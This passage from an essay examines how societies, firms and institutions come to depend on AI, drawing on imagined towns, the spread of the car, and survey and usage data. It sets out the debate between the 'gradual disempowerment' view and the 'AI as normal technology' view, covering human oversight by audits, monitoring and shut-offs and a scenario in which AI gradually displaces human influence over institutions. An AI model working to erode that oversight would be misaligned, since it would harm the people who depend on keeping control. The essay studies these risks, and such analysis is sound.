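Most of the evidence so far concerns individuals, but the forecast's fifth premise is about society. The premise equates a society's dependence on AI with the sum of its members' reliance on it. Two imagined towns show that this sum can be a very poor measure of a society's dependence.

In the imaginary town of Gridley, nobody uses a chatbot, but the hospital uses AI to read scans and assign beds, the bank uses it to approve loans and stop suspicious payments, and the power company uses it to decide which generators to run. In Chatwell, another imaginary town, everyone talks to a chatbot every day about recipes, homework and their love lives, but they could all stop tomorrow without losing anything important. Chatwell's hospital, bank and power company work as they did in 2015.

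Gridley depends on AI far more than Chatwell does. If every AI system failed for a month, people in Gridley would face cancelled surgeries, frozen accounts and power cuts, while people in Chatwell would have to look up recipes again.

A survey of students would suggest the opposite and lead a forecaster to worry about the wrong town. In Gridley, no students would report using AI, and they would sincerely say that life without it would be no harder. In Chatwell, every student would be a daily user, and many would score highly on a questionnaire that treats a better mood after chatting as a symptom.

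Other software has already put people in Gridley's position. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Probably few of the stranded passengers had heard of CrowdStrike, and a survey of their computer habits would not have shown that they depended on it.

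An institution can become dependent even if everyone in it keeps their skills. Suppose a bank employs 200 clerks who each process 50 loan applications a week by hand, or 10,000 in all. It installs an AI system and keeps 20 clerks to check the results. They practise regularly and stay as skilled as before. If the system fails, they can process only 1,000 applications a week, a tenth of what the bank needs. Researchers who tested each clerk without AI, as was done with the Polish and Norwegian doctors, would find no loss of skill.

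Adding up individuals' dependence on AI can also overstate how much a group depends on it. If eight of the ten people in an office can no longer do the accounts without AI but the other two can, the office can still do them during an outage.

### How a convenience becomes a necessity

Competition is often the first step towards this kind of dependence. Suppose firms charge $100 for a job that costs them $95, and AI cuts the cost to $85. The first firm to adopt it earns $15 a job instead of $5. Once most firms have it, they undercut one another until the price falls to $90. Adopters then earn $5 a job again, while a firm without AI loses $5. Customers are better off, but no firm can give up AI alone without losing money, although all of them would earn as much as before if they gave it up together. Students are in a similar position if they would vote to ban AI but won't stop using it while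 their classmates do.

The alternatives to AI then disappear. The bank shuts its branches because few people visit them, and the software supplier stops selling the version without AI. Staff who knew the old method retire, and colleges stop teaching it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this can start before the AI can do the work well. If people expect a machine to take over a skill, students have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it, and the resulting shortage makes the machine more necessary.

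Finally, people start to write rules and design buildings on the assumption that AI will be available, and each decision is sensible given the ones before it. A regulator sets a reporting deadline that only firms with AI can meet, or a hospital opens a new wing with too few desks for the staff it would need without AI.

### The car

Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900. Most belonged to rich people, who drove them for sport and took a train or a carriage when they had to be somewhere on time. A survey of motorists that year would have found that they were enthusiastic about cars but hardly depended on them.

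Ford launched the Model T at $850 in 1908 and was selling it for less than $300 by the mid-1920s. By 1930 the United States had about 23 million cars, roughly three for every four households. Most owners could still have managed without one, because towns were compact and had streetcars.

Over the next few decades that became much harder. As passengers bought cars, transit companies cut services, which led more passengers to buy cars. Americans took about 23 billion trips on public transport in 1946, when wartime habits still inflated the number, and fewer than 7 billion a year in the early 1970s. Cities made builders provide parking, which pushed buildings further apart, and zoning rules kept shops away from houses. From 1956 the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of the interstate highways. The share of American children aged 5 to 14 who walked or cycled to school fell from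 about half in 1969 to 13 percent in 2009, partly because their schools were further away.

About nine in ten American households now have a car. In many suburbs, people need a car whether or not they like driving, and those who can't drive and have to ask for lifts suffer most. The first motorists' behaviour didn't show this, because they drove in towns where people didn't yet need cars.

Whether a town came to need cars also depended on politics. Dutch planners were rebuilding cities for cars too, until the 1970s oil crisis and protests over road deaths helped to change their plans. About a quarter of trips in the Netherlands are now by bicycle, but reaching that share took decades of new paths and street closures.

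Dependence on AI may be easier to undo in one respect, since a firm can replace software faster than a country can move its houses. But replacing people takes longer than replacing software. If Gridley's hospital lost its radiologists, it could need ten years or more to train new ones.

### How far firms have gone

The best figures on American firms come from the Census Bureau. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share using AI was between 50 and 60 percent, so large banks are closer to Gridley's than small shops are.

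Few of these firms seem dependent yet. More than half used AI in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, where an outage would be a nuisance. Two thirds used it mostly to help staff with their tasks, and only 2 percent had cut jobs because of it, so most firms still have the people they would need to work without AI. But employment was more likely to be falling at firms that used AI in more functions and at firms that had invested more in using it. Once the researchers allowed for these two factors, they found no link between workers' own use of AI for their tasks and falling employment. If that pattern holds, counting the employees who use chatbots would miss the kind of adoption that makes it harder for a firm to stop using AI.

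The speed of the change is uncertain. The Census Bureau's main measure of AI use rose from 3.7 percent of firms in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). But the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the bureau broadened its question that November, so some of the rise since then may come from the new wording.

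*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to examine how much firms use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and manage for their staff, after they adopt it. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Firms that already had it in June 2025 quadrupled their use, which accounts for about half of the growth. In early 2026, use began growing faster among firms that had adopted it at quite different times, so improvements to the product probably mattered more than each firm's experience with it.

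Early corporate adopters were as unusual as early individual ones. Among listed American companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Adopters had also spent more on research and organisation in earlier years. Smaller firms may lack the staff to rebuild their work around AI, or they may buy software in which someone else has already done that rebuilding.

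### Work with nobody in the conversation

Companies can also connect their own software to an AI model through an API (application programming interface), so that a program sends the requests and uses the answers. Anthropic has compared these requests with conversations on the Claude.ai website. It classes use as automated if the user hands over a task with little discussion, and as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude or tries to learn something.

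| Measure | Claude.ai website | Companies' and developers' API |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that was automated, August 2025 | about 50% | 77% |
| Share of task types that were mostly automated, August 2025 | 47% | 97% |
| Share of use in the ten most common tasks, August 2025 | not given | 28% |
| Share of use in the ten most common tasks, February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

Use through the API is more concentrated in a few tasks and needs people less. If a model fails, everyone who has given it the same task has the same problem at once, and there may be no employee in the conversation to notice. Customer service, including automated help with bills, is one example. Anthropic also found that finding and contacting possible customers, and watching financial markets to suggest trades, had each at least doubled their share in the three months to February 2026.

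The 77 percent figure may be out of date, because Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the automated share of API use had fallen sharply since its previous report. Much of that use is also programming, which is easier to hand over than most work. In its June report, Anthropic compared blog posts that people wrote with Claude in its chat products and in Claude Code, an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. A post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and one instruction in Claude Code. Individuals use Claude Code too, so the product seems to matter as much as whether the user is a firm.

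Appel and colleagues found two further signs that some business use could be hard to give up. Complex tasks need a lot of background information, which is often scattered across a firm's departments and in employees' heads. Firms may have to reorganise their records before AI can do such work, and those that have done so have a reason to keep using AI. Demand also seemed to respond little to price. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 10 percent more had only about 3 percent less use. Because this compares different tasks, it doesn't show what a particular firm would do if its bill went up.

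### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that institutions will stop needing people. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the United States' economic output for over a century, which gives workers money to spend and firms a reason to make what workers want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so they have reasons to educate and listen to them.

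If AI took over most work, that pressure would weaken without anyone choosing to weaken it. A firm that insisted on human approval would lose business to one that didn't. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would gain less from educating its citizens, much as governments that live on oil revenue can ignore theirs. Police forces and armies of machines would not refuse orders. Politicians might still hold office but rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, which is close to Altman's example of a president who can do no better than follow ChatGPT.

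People would presumably notice and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedies move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people whose work has lost its value, for example, they become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues don't say that any of this has happened. They argue from incentives, and their argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people at nearly all mental work, which no earlier machine did. The steady 60 percent is a reason for doubt, because it survived a century of automation, but it can't show what would happen with such a machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose power.

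In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change before they benefit much from it. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

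They also answer the argument from competition. Races to cut corners on safety were common in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and ended when regulators made companies pay for the harm. They expect firms to keep control of AI because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. They concede that AI could worsen inequality and concentrate power, but think these serious harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

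Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that a person who must approve every decision will end up as a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise it even by these means. Evidence from today's firms can't settle this, since most have kept their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though Kulveit and colleagues think it is one of the main ways governments could come to need their citizens less. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators have handled social media badly, partly because its harm is hard to prove. The harm from losing a skill or a fallback would also be hard to prove, unlike the harm from a steamboat explosion.

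Slow adoption would give people time to object, but it would not make the result easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor want designers to make AI systems' actions reversible, but that would not necessarily let a society stop depending on AI. The car took half a century to become a necessity in America, and few countries could now do without electricity for a week. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related objection, that a change can be slow and still be unlike any before it. Kapoor and Narayanan stood by their account of slow economic change in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Both sides nonetheless expect societies to come to depend on AI, as the forecast concludes, and this will be true even if AI turns out to be as normal as electricity.

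### Tools from home

Forecasters can still learn from people's own habits, because employees carry them into institutions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78 percent of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI to employers, who may buy more of it if they fear what their staff are using instead. The paper also cites a later international survey in which 70 percent of those who used AI for work used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 percent used both.

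Such use occurs in places like Gridley's power company. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which covers operators of critical infrastructure, describes individuals adopting AI faster than their organisations make rules for it, often through personal accounts or AI features in software the organisation already owns. A power company could therefore come to rely on AI before its managers had made any decision about it.

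It is harder to show that unofficial use usually comes first. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5 percent of firms, workers were using AI although the firm had not adopted it in a business function. They also found firms that had adopted it but whose workers did not use it for their tasks. Their survey covers a single period, so it can't show which came first in firms that had both. The records of ChatGPT Enterprise can't show this either, because they leave out what employees did on personal accounts before their company signed up. Establishing the order would require surveying the staff and managers of the same firms year after year.

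Spreadsheets are a good precedent for tools that employees adopt before their firms do. Around 1980, many managers bought an Apple II computer to run VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, without waiting for their company's computing department. Firms later standardised on spreadsheets and built their budgets around them. But these early users were adults with accounts to do, so a forecaster watching students would have missed them.

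Today's young users may have more influence on how far society depends on AI once they run its institutions. In firms with ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career workers and trainees who used it sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. If these workers keep the habit, firms will eventually have managers who find it natural to hand work to AI. But the executives now deciding how far to rebuild their companies around AI are among its lighter users, so institutions can become dependent on it well before the heavy users are in charge.

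People's habits outside work can also make others depend on a technology. American motorists founded a national association in 1902 and campaigned for better roads, which made cars more useful to everyone else and eventually harder to avoid. Young people who use AI could similarly press for it in schools and public services, though so many of them dislike it that they might also vote to restrict it. They may have more influence as customers than as voters, because customers don't need to organise or even have an opinion about AI. If most of a bank's customers prefer to ask a chatbot, the bank has little reason to keep its telephone line open, and once it closes the line, customers who never wanted a chatbot will need one too.
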